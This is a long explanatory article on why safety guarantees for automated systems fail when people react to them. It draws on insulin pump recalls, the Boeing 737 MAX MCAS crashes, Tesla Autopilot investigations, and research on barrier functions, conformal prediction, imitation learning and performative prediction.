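According to the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing*, the problem was a clear retainer ring that locks the insulin cartridge into MiniMed 600-series pumps. The ring can break if someone drops the pump or bumps it on a hard surface, according to Medtronic's letter to users, *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE RECALL*. A loose cartridge can leave a gap, so the pump delivers less insulin than it should. This matches the first half of the simulated scenario.

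The overdose can happen when a user finds the cartridge loose and pushes it back in while the tubing is still connected to the body. This can force in a large dose within moments, without a blockage clearing or a correction bolus. People tend to push loose parts back into place, so this too is an ordinary response. Someone could suffer both effects by correcting for the missing insulin and then pushing the cartridge back in, but neither the FDA nor Medtronic describes such a case.

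The FDA's original notice covered 322,005 pumps in the United States. By February 2020, Medtronic had received 26,421 complaints and knew of 2,175 injuries and one death, according to the American College of Physicians' news item *Insulin pumps recalled due to incorrect dosing* (2020). The lawsuit's figure of 20,000 injuries is about nine times that injury count and closer to the number of complaints. In October 2021, Medtronic extended the recall to every pump with a clear ring, damaged or not, which brought the US total to 463,464.

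These numbers do not show how many people the ring harmed. In a later notice, the FDA warned that the reported injuries and deaths may not have been directly related to the ring. Medtronic says that a review with independent clinical experts found no direct correlation, though the company has an interest in that conclusion.

A more recent recall, of a different product with a different defect, shows how insulin can leak unnoticed. In March 2026, Insulet told users to stop using certain batches of its Omnipod 5, a disposable insulin pump worn on the skin. The FDA's database entry describes a tear that lets insulin leak. The pump may not sound an alarm, and glucose may not respond as expected to extra insulin, according to the FDA's *Insulin pump recall Insulet removes certain Omnipod 5 Pods*. The system may alert the user when automated delivery reaches its limits, but it does not detect the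 leak. By 17 April, Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths.

Insulin that has leaked out cannot reach the body later, so this defect does not produce the overdose in the simulated scenario. It could cause a different overdose when the user changes the pod, although the FDA does not report any such case. Suppose a quarter of each dose leaks and the user, not knowing why glucose is high, changes the settings to raise each dose by a third. The body then gets the right amount (¾ × 4/3 = 1), but a sound pod with the same settings would deliver a third too much.

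*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) had already listed assured insulin delivery among the preconditions for safe automatic control. But the log mainly records the pump's attempted deliveries.

### One faulty sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were almost new Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both, a false reading from one sensor led the automation to push the nose down repeatedly.

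The sensor measures the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose when the angle seemed too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call this kind of adjustment *trim*. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor it used on the Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high.

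Each MCAS activation could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over a little more than nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it and trim the other way with a switch on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still showed a high angle. If the pilots did not fully reverse each movement, the stabiliser moved further towards nose-down with each round. As an invented example, if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reverse 2 degrees of that, after five rounds it is 2.5 degrees further towards nose-down than at the start.

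The Lion Air captain trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, so neither pilot had read about it there. But the false reading did set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Maity and colleagues (2024), who use the MCAS fault as a test case but wrongly call the aircraft a Boeing 787, point out that the pilot did not know a faulty sensor was controlling the plane.

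During certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted trim and counter it within about four seconds. In that time, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser by about 1 degree. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, long enough for a full activation, and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found in 2019 that when Boeing tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS activation, it had not simulated the sensor failure behind it, so the pilots did not have to deal with the stall warning and conflicting instruments at the same time.

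Other crews' experience shows how much depended on the diagnosis. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the electric power to the stabiliser trim and completed the flight. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but at their high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand, so electric trim was their only effective means of trimming the nose up. Restoring the power also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser again, and it pushed the nose down once more.

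The two papers by Maity and colleagues classify this fault differently. The 2023 paper lists angle-of-attack sensor errors as known and the missing protection in the 737 MAX as a gap in one product. The 2024 paper calls the MCAS problem an unknown error. The 2023 description seems better, because engineers knew that such sensors fail, but Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with a false reading, repeated trim and several alerts together.

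### Drivers who rely on partial automation

In the driving case, partial automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The hidden problem is a limit in what the software can detect or handle, so nothing has to break for an accident to happen. A driver may learn about the limit only when the car fails to react.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 reported crashes of Tesla cars that had allegedly been using Autopilot. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of the crashes for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. Of the other 467 crashes, 211 involved the Tesla hitting something in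 front of it, 145 involved it leaving the road on a slippery surface, and 111 involved it leaving the road after the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines the frontal crashes more closely. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact:

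| Time visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |
| 2–5 seconds | 42 |
| 5–10 seconds | 40 |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres. In 82% of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA had data on drivers' actions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before the crash. Usable warning times are shorter than the times in the table, because a driver who is looking elsewhere first has to notice the hazard.

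Tesla requires constant supervision, so these drivers were wrong to rely on the car, but it was an ordinary mistake after many uneventful journeys. NHTSA calls what happened foreseeable misuse. The drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged at the time, so the car's monitoring gave no sign that anything was wrong. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive automation, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust.

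All these figures come from crashes. They leave out every driver who looked up in time, so we cannot use them to estimate how often drivers miss a hazard or to judge whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. The crash count is also incomplete, because Tesla's remote data mostly capture crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

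The accidental switch-offs are closer to the insulin example. A driver turns the wheel a little, perhaps to move away from a lorry. If the force exceeds a threshold, Autosteer switches off but the cruise control stays on. Because the car keeps its speed, the driver may think the automation is still driving while the car drifts out of its lane. NHTSA found 55 such crashes in its detailed analysis, 43 of them less than five seconds after the driver's input. NHTSA also tested other makers' systems, which let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping automatically.

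Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to improve the warnings and reduce confusion about which functions were on. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars had received the remedy by January 2026. When NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. Updated cars had been in at least 20 crashes by May 2024, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA's tests with the camera obscured also found no difference between old and updated software in when the warnings began. The crash count is hard to interpret without the distance driven, so the test result is more informative.

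### Newer systems and late warnings

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also needs a supervising driver. It relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's own analysis suggests that an updated version of the software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

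These drivers faced two hidden problems. The cameras had a poor view, and the software that should have reported this did not. A driver may notice the glare but cannot tell from it how much the cameras can still detect. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA suggests that the drivers may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. NHTSA asks Tesla how much time passes between an obstruction appearing, the system recognising it, the alert and FSD switching off.

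S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA (2026) planned to analyse six more incidents that may be related. A separate investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports 62 complaints, and says many drivers described no warning before the car behaved erratically. Drivers in a crash have a reason to blame the car, so their accounts need checking against the vehicle's data.

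In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from federal filings. The filings list Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but this does not establish that either caused the crashes.

### What if the person had done nothing?

In each of these cases, an ordinary action turned a fault or a design quirk into an immediate danger. In the insulin example, a user who did nothing would have received 7.5 units in total, the right amount but late. Glucose would have stayed high for longer and then come down. The surplus insulin came entirely from the user's correction. The immediate danger also came from a person's action when someone pushed a loose cartridge back into a connected pump, or nudged the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer.

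In the 737 MAX, the hazard came mainly from the automation. If the Lion Air captain had done nothing, the aircraft would probably have crashed sooner, because his trimming kept it in the air. The main human contribution was Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would work out what was happening. Boeing later addressed this by redesigning MCAS, which now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

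In most of the frontal Autopilot crashes, the driver did nothing until the last second, so there was hardly any response to take away. The ordinary behaviour that contributed to the crash came earlier, when the driver stopped watching closely.

In each case, people lacked a piece of information that would have changed their response. The insulin user did not know that a dose was still on its way, and the Lion Air pilots did not know that one sensor was driving the trim. Some Tesla drivers did not know that Autosteer was off, or that the cameras had very poor visibility. An insulin user may have an hour or more to find out, while a driver may have only a few seconds.

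General advice to intervene more, or less, would therefore not help. Telling insulin users never to correct a high reading would protect them if a dose was delayed but harm them if the insulin had leaked away. Medtronic could give precise instructions for a loose cartridge (stop using the pump, do not reinsert the cartridge while connected, switch to the back-up plan) because users can see and feel the fault. A user with a hidden blockage sees only a rising glucose curve, which looks much the same as the rise after a meal whose carbohydrates were miscounted.

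## Why do safety guarantees fail when people react to the system?

Most human inputs are responses to the state of the plant. An insulin pump user with a hidden blockage gives a correction bolus because glucose is rising, a driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting, and a pilot trims because the nose is dropping. Yet many safety proofs treat human inputs as random noise, unrelated to the plant's state. When people react to the system, that assumption is false, so the system can be unsafe in use even if the proof's mathematics is correct.

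### The barrier condition

Without the settings and personal coefficients, the equation for a system with a person in the loop is

dX/dt = f(X) + g(X)·(π(X) + u_ex)

In the insulin model that Banerjee and colleagues use, the state X consists of sensor glucose, insulin in the tissue fluid and insulin in the blood. The model is control-affine, so in any state, doubling the combined dose from controller and user, π(X) + u_ex, doubles its contribution to the rate of change of X.

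To prove safety, an engineer looks for a *barrier function* h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) defines safety as *forward invariance*: a system that starts where h(X) ≥ 0 stays there. In its simplest form, the condition that ensures this is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(X), with α > 0

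The state may approach the boundary, but it must approach more slowly the closer it gets. Suppose h = G − 70, where G is glucose in mg/dL, and α is 0.02 per minute, an invented value. At 120 mg/dL, h is 50, so glucose may fall by at most 1 mg/dL per minute. At 80 mg/dL the limit is 0.2, and at 70 glucose may not fall at all.

This h is too simple for a real insulin pump. A dose takes some time to affect glucose, so when glucose reaches 80 and is falling fast, the controller can no longer slow the fall. A usable barrier has to account for insulin that has not yet acted, for instance by replacing G with the lowest glucose the model predicts if the pump stops now.

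### Guarantees for the worst case

The barrier condition includes u_ex, so the designer has to assume something about what the user will do. One option is to assume only a limit on the user's dose. If the user can add anything from 0 to 2 units, the designer requires the condition to hold at both 0 and 2. Because the model is control-affine, dh/dt changes linearly with the user's dose, so the condition also holds for every dose in between.

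This guarantee covers users who react to their glucose, because it makes no assumption about why or when they add insulin. It fails only if someone exceeds the limit or if the model of the body is wrong. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends barrier functions to cases where the real dynamics differ from the modelled ones.

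The drawback of worst-case control is that it is too cautious. Suppose a user may take a 9-unit correction at any time, and each unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL. To stay above the threshold of 70 mg/dL without relying on the user to eat, the controller would have to keep glucose at 250 mg/dL or higher. No one would accept such a pump. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, make the same objection to worst-case control of cars among pedestrians.

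A designer can also enforce a tighter limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests in which a barrier-based filter supervised the pilot of an F-16. The filter left the pilot in control when that was safe and otherwise changed the pilot's commands as little as possible to respect limits on altitude, position and acceleration. An insulin pump can cap a correction bolus in the same way. With a cap of 2 units, the reserve in the example shrinks from 180 to 40 mg/dL. But the cap applies only to insulin that the pump recognises as a correction, so someone can get around it by entering fake carbs or injecting with a pen.

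### Guarantees that assume independent noise

The other option is to treat the user's doses as random draws from a known distribution and prove that harm is improbable. This allows tighter control, because large doses at bad moments are rare. The usual version also assumes that the draws are independent of the plant's state and of each other.

To see how much this matters, divide the day into 48 half-hour periods, and suppose the controller and the user each give extra insulin in 10% of them. If they act independently, both do so in

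0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of periods, or about once every two days. Now suppose both respond to the same high readings, so that the user gives extra insulin in 90% of the periods in which the controller does. The overlap is then

0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

or more than four periods a day. If they always react together, it reaches 10%. A designer who had decided to tolerate double doses in 2% of periods would have certified this system. Checking the two sets of doses separately would not reveal the problem, because each party still gives extra insulin in exactly 10% of periods. Dependence can also make a system safer. A user who sees that the pump is already responding may hold back, and the overlap then falls below 1%.

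Banerjee and colleagues show the dangerous case in a simulation. They trained a neural network to find a barrier for an AID controller. For starting glucose between 110 and 140 mg/dL, the controller kept glucose in that range as long as nobody intervened. After a 100 g meal with a 2-unit bolus, it could bring glucose back to 120 mg/dL in about three hours. But two hours after the meal, when glucose should be back in range according to clinical advice, the user saw a reading above 300 mg/dL. With a correction factor of 20 mg/dL per unit, the standard formula gives (300 − 120) ÷ 20 = 9 units. The user took 9 units, and glucose fell below 70 mg/dL. A 15 g snack then sent it above 180 mg/dL, which could prompt another correction.

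The certificate covered an eventual return to a safe level, so it allowed the long period of high glucose that made the user act. The assumption that the user's input, u_ex, is independent of X then fails. Banerjee and colleagues instead blame the control-affine assumption, but their equation for the controller and user together is still control-affine, since it just adds u_ex to the controller's dose. Maity and colleagues describe the problem more accurately when they write that human inputs are causally related to what people observe. They add that a stochastic process may therefore not capture these inputs. That is true of independent noise, but a random process whose probabilities depend on the state could represent a user who usually corrects above 250 mg/dL and rarely below 180.

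### Limits that move with the data

A barrier can also fail when the system calculates its limits from data that a fault has distorted. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, study an aircraft that receives the sum of the pilot's and the automation's commands. A filter limits the automation to keep the pilot's workload, measured by the size of the pilot's commands and how quickly they change, within an acceptable range. In earlier designs, this range adapts to the flight. Faulty automation changes the flight, the range adapts to that change, and the filter keeps admitting the faulty commands.

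To stop the range from drifting, they calculate it from a simulated copy of the pilot and aircraft flying without assistance, and keep the real flight close to that copy. This worked in simulations of an F-16 with four severe kinds of faulty assistance. The proof assumes that the pilot is well trained and can be described by a simple linear model, and that the filter can always switch the assistance off and leave the pilot flying safely. An insulin pump lacks that option, because switching it off does not remove the insulin already under the skin.

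### Predictions about people who respond

*Conformal prediction* turns past prediction errors into a margin without assuming a particular noise distribution. With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, for example, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The next error has at least a 90% chance of falling within this margin, provided that the new data are *exchangeable* with the old, meaning that shuffling old and new together would not change any probabilities.

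People who react to a system break this condition too. A car that keeps a wider margin around pedestrians drives differently, and pedestrians respond to the new driving, so errors measured under the old driving no longer describe them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They aimed to keep 90% of the pedestrian's paths within the margin, but when they calibrated it only once, the share fell to almost zero. That margin was about 0.54 in the simulation's units, while a method that allowed for the reaction settled at about 0.78. The 90% guarantee failed, although a path outside the margin does not necessarily mean a collision, since this pedestrian moves away from the car.

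The method runs each driving plan 1,000 times and measures the errors again. Before switching to a new plan, it widens the margin by the most that the pedestrian's path could change in response. With this change, coverage stayed at the target. The probabilistic guarantee therefore depends on a worst-case limit on human reactions. The method also needs a safe first plan, which in practice means starting with a very wide margin.

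Multiplying how strongly the plan responds to the margin by how strongly the pedestrian responds to the plan gives a number, κ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin settles if κ is below 1/3 and there is enough data. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, they used κ = 0.6 and the margin still shrank from 8 metres to about 1, so the condition is stricter than necessary. Even margins calibrated only once led to no collisions in that simulation, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid everyone.

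Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found that conformal margins can miss a vehicle's true position more or less often than intended. In their simulation of three vehicles that all used these margins, one-time calibration led to misses 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles, only one of which used margins, the miss rate was 0.3% against a target of 15%, and the vehicle using margins was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. Recalibrating over several rounds and retraining the predictor reduced the miss rate to 7.1% with three vehicles. Without retraining, the margins seemed to settle after four rounds but began to change again when the researchers continued. The 40.4% miss rate overstates the danger, because the three vehicles collided in only 2.3% of runs with one-time calibration, compared with 35.2% without margins.

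All the road users and aircraft in these studies are simulated, and the designers could measure or control how strongly the simulated agents react. Someone would have to measure how strongly real pedestrians react on the road.

The guarantee can also be repaired if a measurable quantity accounts for the shift. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) train a generative model to produce synthetic movement data for different values of a quantity such as traffic density. The planner observes the current density and calibrates its margin on matching data. An insulin system could perhaps do the same with exercise if the user wore an activity tracker. It could not do so with fake carbs, because no sensor records whether a meal entry is true.

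### How small errors compound

In the cases so far, someone reacts to a system that otherwise works as intended. A learned controller can also shift its own data by making a small mistake that puts it in a situation its training data did not cover. Researchers have studied this most closely in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a program that makes a mistake with probability p in the situations an expert encounters. It then runs for T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If J stands for total expected cost,

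J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²·p

The bound contains T² because one mistake can lead to many more. At each step, the program has a chance of about p of making its first mistake. That mistake may put it in a state the expert never visited, where the 1-in-1,000 error rate from testing no longer applies. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. Adding up the remaining steps over all possible times of the first mistake, weighted by p, gives about T²·p/2, which is within the bound.

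For p = 0.001 and 100 steps, a program whose mistakes did not affect later ones would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound allows 10. Over 200 steps, the average doubles to 0.2 and the bound quadruples to 40. The program cannot make more mistakes than there are steps, so the bound is not useful once it exceeds T. The test score p is the same in both cases. It measures how the program does in the expert's situations, which is little guide to how it will do in those it creates.

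Ross and colleagues show that the bound is tight, because some tasks do produce quadratic growth. But if a single mistake does little harm because a good controller could recover within a few steps, and if the program has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself, growth is only linear in T. To get that low error rate, they propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program runs, the expert gives the right action for every state it reached, and the program retrains on all the data collected so far. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no harm.

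A user's reaction can stop an insulin program from recovering from small dosing errors, which would otherwise be easy to offset because glucose changes slowly. If a program copied from expert dosing gives slightly too little insulin after dinner, the user may add a manual bolus, and the program then faces a combination of glucose and insulin on board that was rare in the expert's data. DAgger would require the program to reach such states before anyone could label them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a person.

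### Models that change their own data

The usual remedy for shift is to retrain the model on newer data, but if people react to the model, those data also depend on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

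Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data people produce when that model is in use. Retraining picks the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous ones. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data produced under it returns the same model.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here, ε is the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the prediction error curves upwards around the best fit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change with the data. The condition on ε requires that people not react too strongly to changes in the model. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, convergence is not guaranteed if this condition or either of the assumptions behind γ and β fails. Binny and Dixit used this framework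 for their vehicles. For a similar reason, their margins settle when the product of two sensitivities is below 1.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one of two equally likely situations, the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ, while the model predicts 0.5 + θ. (In the other situation, the signs are reversed.) Each retraining therefore gives

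new θ = μ + ε × old θ

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining moves a model from 0 to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, approaching μ ÷ (1 − ε), or about 0.267. At that point the model predicts a 76.7% chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. But squared error is lowest at μ ÷ (1 − 2ε) = 0.4, where the model predicts 90% and the coin lands heads 80% of the time. The stronger forecast is less accurate as a probability, but it makes the coin more predictable. So retraining can settle on a model that doesn't have the lowest error, and the error measure need not include safety.

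### Retraining on a false meal entry

The same mathematics applies to an insulin system that learns from its log. In this hypothetical case, a user eats 50 g of carbohydrate and needs 5 units, so the true carb ratio is 10 g per unit. The user enters 60 g. A learning program works out from the glucose curve that 5 units was the right dose, and infers a ratio of

60 ÷ 5 = 12 g per unit

If the user later honestly enters 50 g, the system gives 50 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.2 units, about 0.8 too few. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a user who fears hypoglycaemia enters 40 g for the same meal, the program learns a ratio of 8 and gives 6.25 units when the user later enters an honest 50 g. At 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra 1.25 units lower glucose by about 60 mg/dL more than intended, enough to take someone from 120 to below 70.

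What happens after several rounds of retraining depends on how the user responds to the new ratio. Let R be the current ratio, and suppose that the user enters

50 + 5s·(R − 10) grams

where s is the strength of the reaction. With s = 0 the user is always honest. With s = 1 the user adjusts each entry by exactly enough to get 5 units. The program divides the entry by 5, so the next ratio is 10 + s·(R − 10). Starting from 12, this gives:

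| Strength of reaction (s) | Ratio after 1, 2 and 3 rounds (g per unit) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 10, 10 | Corrects itself at once |
| 0.5 | 11, 10.5, 10.25 | Approaches the true ratio |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | Keeps the wrong ratio |
| 1.2 | 12.4, 12.9, 13.5 | Moves further away |

The case s = 1 is the hardest to notice because the false entry and the wrong ratio cancel out, as they do for someone who always overestimates by the same percentage. The program's predictions then fit the log perfectly, so neither the user nor the developer has a reason to look for a problem.

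Two results from 2026 show that retraining can still work when people react strongly to the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a product. He proves that retraining with suitable regularisation (a penalty that restrains the parameters) converges to the direction of this stable signal, however strong the model's influence is. In the insulin case, the stable signal would be the body's response to food. Knowing only the signal's direction may be enough to rank products, but an insulin dose depends on its size, which the result does not cover.

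*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a way to achieve stability without limiting how strongly people react. The system draws at random from a mixture of models instead of using a single one. Farina and Perdomo had earlier shown that a broad class of learning algorithms produces such mixtures. This could suit a recommender system, but a clinician probably wouldn't agree to a carb ratio drawn at random before each meal. Stability also still refers to prediction error, so a stable mixture could include dangerous doses.

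### Why the log cannot easily separate the person from the body

Retraining would be safer if the program could learn the body's response to insulin and ignore the user's habits. This is hard to do from the log of a system in use, because what prompts the user to give insulin also affects glucose.

In an invented example, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. On some afternoons the user eats an unannounced snack that would raise glucose by 100 mg/dL, notices the rise early and takes 2 units, which cancel it. On other afternoons there is no snack and no dose. The log therefore records no change in glucose with either 0 or 2 units, and a program that compares the afternoons will estimate that insulin has no effect. If the user takes only 1 unit for each snack, glucose still rises by 50 mg/dL on those afternoons, so insulin appears to raise it.

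In general, let d be the rise that the unrecorded food would cause, b the true effect of one unit, and k the number of units the user takes per mg/dL of rise. The dose is u = k·d, and the change in glucose is

d − b·u = (1/k − b)·u

The comparison gives only the difference 1/k − b. Many combinations of user and body produce the same difference, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. For example, the difference rises by 25 if a blocked cannula halves the insulin's effect, so that b falls from 50 to 25. It also rises by 25 if the user becomes more cautious and takes 2 units for a rise of 150 mg/dL instead of 100.

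An analyst can separate the two if some doses vary for reasons unrelated to glucose. For example, a user might correct an hour late because of a meeting, or a pump might round doses up or down. Timing also helps, because insulin cannot have caused a rise that began before the dose. The cleanest method is to change doses by small random amounts, but that means giving a person doses that are slightly wrong by the controller's calculation. A complete and accurate record of meals would also help because it measures d directly, but forgotten and false entries remove that information.

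## Can the design allow for the person in advance?

The log of a system in use mixes the user's habits with the body's responses, so it is risky to wait for the log before correcting the controller. Some designers try to account for the person beforehand. They may put a model of the user into the safety proof, or prove safety for anything that happens within a stated limit. Others advise the user before a decision, or automate the task that the user tends to get wrong.

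### A model of the user inside the proof

Banerjee and colleagues used the Control-IQ data from 20 people to learn how users behave, then searched for a controller that stays safe alongside that behaviour. One part of their user model generates meals with a *Markov chain*, in which the next event depends only on the current one. The chain has three states (small, medium and large meals), with sizes worked out separately for each person. Its probabilities come from counting:

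P(i → j) = number of times meal type j followed type i ÷ all meals that followed type i

If a large meal followed 40 out of 100 small ones, for example, the chain moves from small to large with probability 0.4.

The other part predicts the user's bolus from average glucose, insulin on board and carbohydrate. It uses *fuzzy rules* such as "if glucose is high and insulin on board is low, the bolus is large", where a reading can count as partly high. A program learned the rules from 80% of the data and predicted the boluses in the other 20% with a typical error of 0.45, presumably in units of insulin.

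The rules take glucose as an input, so this modelled user reacts to the plant, unlike the independent noise in standard proofs. Software computes an envelope of the boluses the rules could produce after likely meals. A neural network then searches for a barrier function and a matching new controller that work for every bolus in the envelope.

The designer chooses how much behaviour to include by setting a probability p, which was 0.95 for the insulin system. A lower p includes more unusual actions but makes a certificate harder to find, and one may not exist. Banerjee and colleagues describe p in two different ways, as the likelihood of the actions covered and as the probability of staying in the safe set. If p means that the certificate covers 95% of a user's actions, then at about five manual doses a day, one dose would fall outside it about every four days.

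Banerjee and colleagues compared the new controller with two standard ones on five simulated patients. *Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control* reacts to the current error, its history and its trend. *Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a forecast to choose doses.

| Controller | Below 54 mg/dL | Below 70 mg/dL | 70–180 mg/dL | Above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 1% | 4.4% | 68.2% | 27.4% |
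| MPC | 2.6% | 6.8% | 81.2% | 11.9% |
| New controller | 0% | 3% | 81% | 16% |

Only the new controller met the American Diabetes Association's safety criterion of less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Compared with MPC, it cut the time below 70 by about 55 minutes a day and added about an hour above 180. That is probably a good tradeoff, since low glucose is the more immediate danger. But simply giving less insulin would also shift time from low to high glucose, and the comparison doesn't include the new controller without its user model, so we can't tell how much the user model contributed. Glucose was still below 70 for 3% of the time with the new controller, or about 43 minutes a day, so the certificate evidently does not mean that glucose always stays above 70.

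It is also unclear how well the Markov chain reproduces real meals. Banerjee and colleagues report that the simulated meal sizes matched the real ones and give a p-value of 0.041. In the usual test for a difference, a value that low would suggest they did not match.

### What if the person changes?

The rules describe people using Control-IQ, but the certificate is for a different controller. The new controller leaves glucose high for longer, and high readings prompt corrections. The rules allow for this as long as the user responds to a given reading as before. They do not allow for a user who loses patience with the new controller and starts correcting at 200 mg/dL instead of 250, or who forgets more and more boluses over a year, as the French children did. The chain also has no state for a snack the user never enters, or for a run after lunch.

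A model of a pilot can fail in a similar way. Uzun and Yildiz's filter for the F-16 compares the real flight with a simulated one, in which three numbers describe the pilot: how strongly the pilot responds to an error, how far the pilot anticipates, and how much the muscles and nerves delay the response. The equations treat any gap between the two flights as an effect of the automation. If a tired pilot reacts more slowly than the model, the gap grows for that reason alone, and the filter could restrict the assistance just when the pilot needs it.

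One remedy is to keep checking how well the model fits and to trust it less when it fits badly. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied this to a small quadcopter sharing a room with someone on foot. The quadcopter's model assumes that the person takes the shortest route to a known goal. The probability of a step u from position x is

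P(u | x) ∝ e^(β·Q(x, u))

where Q is higher for steps that keep the route short. If β is 0, every step is equally likely. If β is large, the person almost always takes the best step. Other researchers interpret β as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model. Someone who walks around a puddle that the quadcopter cannot see is perfectly rational, and it is the model that is missing something.

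After each observed step, the quadcopter updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with equal belief in β = 10 and β = 0.05, and the person can choose between two routes, one 0.2 m longer than the other. The person takes the longer route 12% of the time if β = 10 and almost 50% of the time if β = 0.05. If they take the longer option three times in a row, belief in β = 10 drops from 50% to 19%, then 5%, then 1%. The forecast of where the person could be spreads out as a result, and the quadcopter keeps further away. The real method uses about ten values of β and gives less weight to older steps, so confidence can recover.

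Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In the first setting, people walked straight to the goal, and adapting β made little difference. In the second, they avoided a coffee spill that was not in the quadcopter's model. The adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed further from the walkers than versions with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, and arrived sooner. In the third, people visited two known goals and then an unknown one. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

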